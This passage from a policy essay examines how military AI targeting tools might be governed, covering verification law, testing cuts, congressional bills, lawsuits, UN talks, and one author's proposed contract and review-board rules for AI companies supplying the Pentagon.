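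"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer under missile attack can do less checking than one whose target has been on file for years. It is harder to judge a commander who lacks time because of a decision to strike 1,000 targets on the first day. It makes more sense to treat that pace as one of the choices the commander has to justify, at least for buildings that will still be there the next day. If the law accepted the pace as a given, the duty to verify would shrink every time an army bought faster software.

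AI can also make the duty more demanding. Once software can compare old and new pictures of every building on a list within minutes, a commander will struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible. By changing Maven after the school strike, the Pentagon may have raised the standard for its own future attacks.

The law's weakness is enforcement. Before a strike, the commander and the military lawyer apply the duty, and both may be working from the same faulty file. Afterwards, the military usually investigates itself and decides how much to publish.

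Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and the United States reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy. These reviews suit a new type of shell better than software that changes every few weeks. Reviewers may also find nothing unlawful about a program that only makes recommendations, since any illegality would come from people acting on them too hastily.

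### Testing and civilian-harm staff

Myers (2023) reported in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* that in December 2023 the whole Pentagon received instructions on reducing civilian harm. Hegseth's later cuts left few specialists to carry them out. In his letter, Senator Gallego asked which civilian-harm staff were working on decision-support systems, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body responsible for fielding autonomous weapons, had any such staff of its own. He had received no reply when NOTUS published its article a week later, but the deadline had not yet passed.

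Testing has come under similar pressure. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the independent office that oversees weapons testing to cut its staff by about half. According to the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”*, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 classed testing, security approvals and contracting rules as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. The commentary argues that this makes oversight a negotiable exception rather than a standard requirement.

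However, the June memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems whose operators can monitor results and take corrective action. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, though some may remain secret. The practical effect of these requirements will depend on how freely the board grants waivers. Tests must also check whether targets are correctly identified. A program that retrieves database entries perfectly would pass a retrieval test and still nominate a school as a target if the database lists it as a barracks.

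### Congress and the defence bill

Congress has more power than any other outside body. It can pass binding limits, withhold money and demand secret briefings. It acts mainly through the annual defence authorisation bill, and in 2026 committees in both chambers put AI provisions into their drafts.

According to NOTUS, the Senate version would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither the bill nor the Pentagon directive that uses the same phrase specifies what that judgement involves. The Senate wording would still be a substantial advance, because a statute would bind the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own directive. A rule about planning attacks could also cover the software that nominates targets, which the directive largely leaves out.

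Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill to keep human authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

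The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). An earlier committee draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update of the policy on autonomous and "AI-enabled" systems, but also a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

None of this seems to be law yet. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the authorisation act by its Senate bill number.

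A separate text, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defense secretary to give notice of waivers issued under the directive. These notices would help members of Congress see when the Pentagon skips a review of an autonomous weapon, but they would not cover targeting programs that never needed a review.

Secrecy limits Congress less than it limits Google, because members can receive classified information. They often have more trouble getting an answer, as legislators seeking the findings on Minab discovered. The Institute for Law & AI argues that sustained interest from even one or a few members can keep a subject among the Pentagon's priorities. It cites a committee on future AI that Congress told the Pentagon to create. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that congressional attention had not kept up with the growing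 links between AI companies and the military, but that more offices had recently been in touch.

Legislation may also become outdated quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be obsolete within six months. That is a good reason to avoid writing rules around particular models, but some rules depend less on the technology. A requirement to record who checked a target, and against what evidence, would make sense whether the records were on paper or in new software.

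### Courts

Courts can award damages, force the release of documents and order the government to stop an action. They have used some of these powers in the disputes over Anthropic and military contracts, but a court is unlikely to be able to stop a strike that nobody outside the military knows about.

Google might even have trouble enforcing its own contract. According to Lawfare, many of these deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual federal purchasing rules. The parties negotiate their own dispute procedure, so whether Google could sue over a misuse depends partly on unpublished clauses.

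Victims face greater obstacles. After the warship Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of the dead sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims because they arose from combat. The ruling is a close precedent against lawsuits over targeting software brought against its suppliers.

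Turner relies on a more recent case, *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*. In 2026 a different appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a contractor for conspiring in torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, even though the contractor had been working for the government, so suppliers are not always immune. But torturing prisoners is very different from selling a general-purpose model that an officer later uses in a mistaken strike, and Turner acknowledges that no court has yet held an AI company liable on a comparable theory. The threat of a lawsuit may make Google keep better records, but it gives little protection to someone living near a target.

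### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, mainly in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks run by consensus, so a few states can block a ban. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

A treaty on those weapons could leave out AI-assisted targeting, because a person formally approves each attack. The US and Chinese statements of November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions are similarly weak protection against hasty approval, since an officer who accepts a nominated target after twenty seconds is still involved. Such statements can be useful if they lead to inspections or a shared minimum standard, but rivals will be reluctant to open their targeting systems to each other.

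### Turner's proposed rules

Turner drafted a detailed alternative while trying to stop Google's agreement, and later published it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, in a form that any AI company could adopt. The framework sets one standard for the use of force and another for surveillance, and provides for a body to review contracts against them.

The standard on force requires an identifiable person to form an independent judgement about each attack. A system fails if its recommendations come too quickly, or are too numerous or complex, for anyone to evaluate properly, "regardless of whether a human is nominally present in the decision chain". Reviewers would consider the number of recommendations per person, the time available for decisions of that difficulty, the quality of the information and the design of the screen. Turner sets no minimum time, which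 avoids the main fault of a fixed limit but leaves more room for argument.

The rules allow automatic defences against missiles and drones in flight. They also allow intelligence analysis that "supports but does not replace" a human targeting decision. If Gemini wrote the misleading summary of the warehouse, the Pentagon could call it permitted analysis. A reviewer could reply that the summary materially contributed to selecting the target and so falls under the standard. Turner's instruction to treat doubtful cases as covered supports the reviewer, but a company would do better to say explicitly that summaries in target files are covered.

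The surveillance standard bars using AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people who are not already under individual investigation. A judge would have to approve any analysis of a named person in the United States. The rules are looser in war zones, where the military could use AI to identify previously unknown people as long as any attack on them met the standard on force. A list like Lavender's might therefore be allowed in some form, but approving its names after a glance would not be.

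Turner also matches each use to what the company can observe:

| Where the model runs | What the company keeps | Permitted military uses |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own cloud | Monitoring, updates and the ability to suspend service | Any that meet both standards |
| Customer's site, with a live connection | The same controls, with access for cleared staff | Any that meet both standards |
| Network with no outside connection | Choice of model and yearly renewal of the licence | Translation, maintenance, logistics and similar work |

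The company would supply only narrow models to disconnected networks, with targeting and profiling abilities removed as far as possible. On connected networks, it would have to be able to suspend service within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. It could loosen ordinary filters for legitimate military work, but would need the review body's approval to remove the monitoring tools. The leaked wording of Google's reported promise to adjust filters does not distinguish between ordinary filters and monitoring tools.

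The review body would have seven members appointed by the chief scientist. At least four would come from AI research, two from the teams that work with government customers, and one from a field other than research or engineering, such as the law of war. Two or three would hold high-level security clearances and give the others unclassified summaries of secret contracts. A contract that might involve targeting would wait ten working days for review, or twenty if the members asked for more time.

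Apart from its control over monitoring tools, the body could only advise. The chief scientist or the chief executive could overrule it but would have to explain why in writing, and an annual report to AI staff would include the number of times this happened. Employees could ask whether their project had passed review, and could refuse to continue working on it if leaders had overruled a finding against it. The company could abolish the body, but only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

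These rules address much of Kirsch's complaint that Google's oversight was not meaningful, but not the strictest version of it, because Google could still change them on its own. They also depend heavily on one executive, the chief scientist. Jeff Dean, whom Turner had in mind for that role, left Google in August. Under Turner's text, the powers pass to the body's chair after such a departure, but a new chief scientist could gradually appoint more compliant members.

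The most damaging objection to Turner's proposal is that the Pentagon would have refused it. Turner agrees, and argues that Google could then have declined to sign. Hegseth had already rejected Anthropic's two restrictions, which were much less demanding. Turner's rules would also have barred a general-purpose Gemini from targeting work on disconnected networks, and the 72-hour suspension now directly conflicts with the June memorandum. Google could not have adopted the full proposal and still signed anything like the April agreement. Turner thinks an early refusal might have helped Google take a joint position with Anthropic and OpenAI. That is possible, but xAI would probably still have supplied the military.

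The objection is much weaker against the internal half of the proposal. Google could appoint reviewers now, tell staff how often its leaders overrule those reviewers, and let engineers leave projects that failed review, all without the Pentagon's permission. Reviewers would see little of what happened after delivery, but they could at least establish what Google had known when it signed.

### Who should decide

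The White House makes a strong case against supplier control, based on a chain of accountability that runs from voters, through civilian and military leaders, to the people who carry out a mission. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Google, who answers to shareholders and may have business to protect in countries on either side of a war. People who admire Anthropic's refusal might object if a different company withheld missile-warning software from an ally to protect its sales in China. Companies also see too little of a war to judge a particular strike, and soldiers could die if an executive guessed wrong.

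The argument is less convincing as a defence of a contract that permits everything lawful, because elected representatives have written very little of the law in this field. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the Senate provisions, told NOTUS that current law is not keeping up with AI. Accountability to voters also requires that voters learn what happened, but days before the midterm elections they were still waiting for the findings on Minab.

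Critics of the Pentagon have their own reasons to want legislation. Lawfare observes that Anthropic's resolve, not a legal safeguard, prevented one use of its model in autonomous weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* adds that Anthropic's planned public offering will make costly restrictions harder to defend to investors.

An independent public inspector would avoid the worst faults of both arrangements. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes technical review bodies with security clearances and the legal authority to verify that safeguards work in classified systems. The June memorandum restricts the power of companies and adversaries over military AI, so it would not obviously block a body created by Congress. Inspectors with access to the logs could check how many nominations each officer approved, how long each review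 lasted and whether anyone opened the original evidence. They could do this after a strike, without delaying it or giving any company a say in it.
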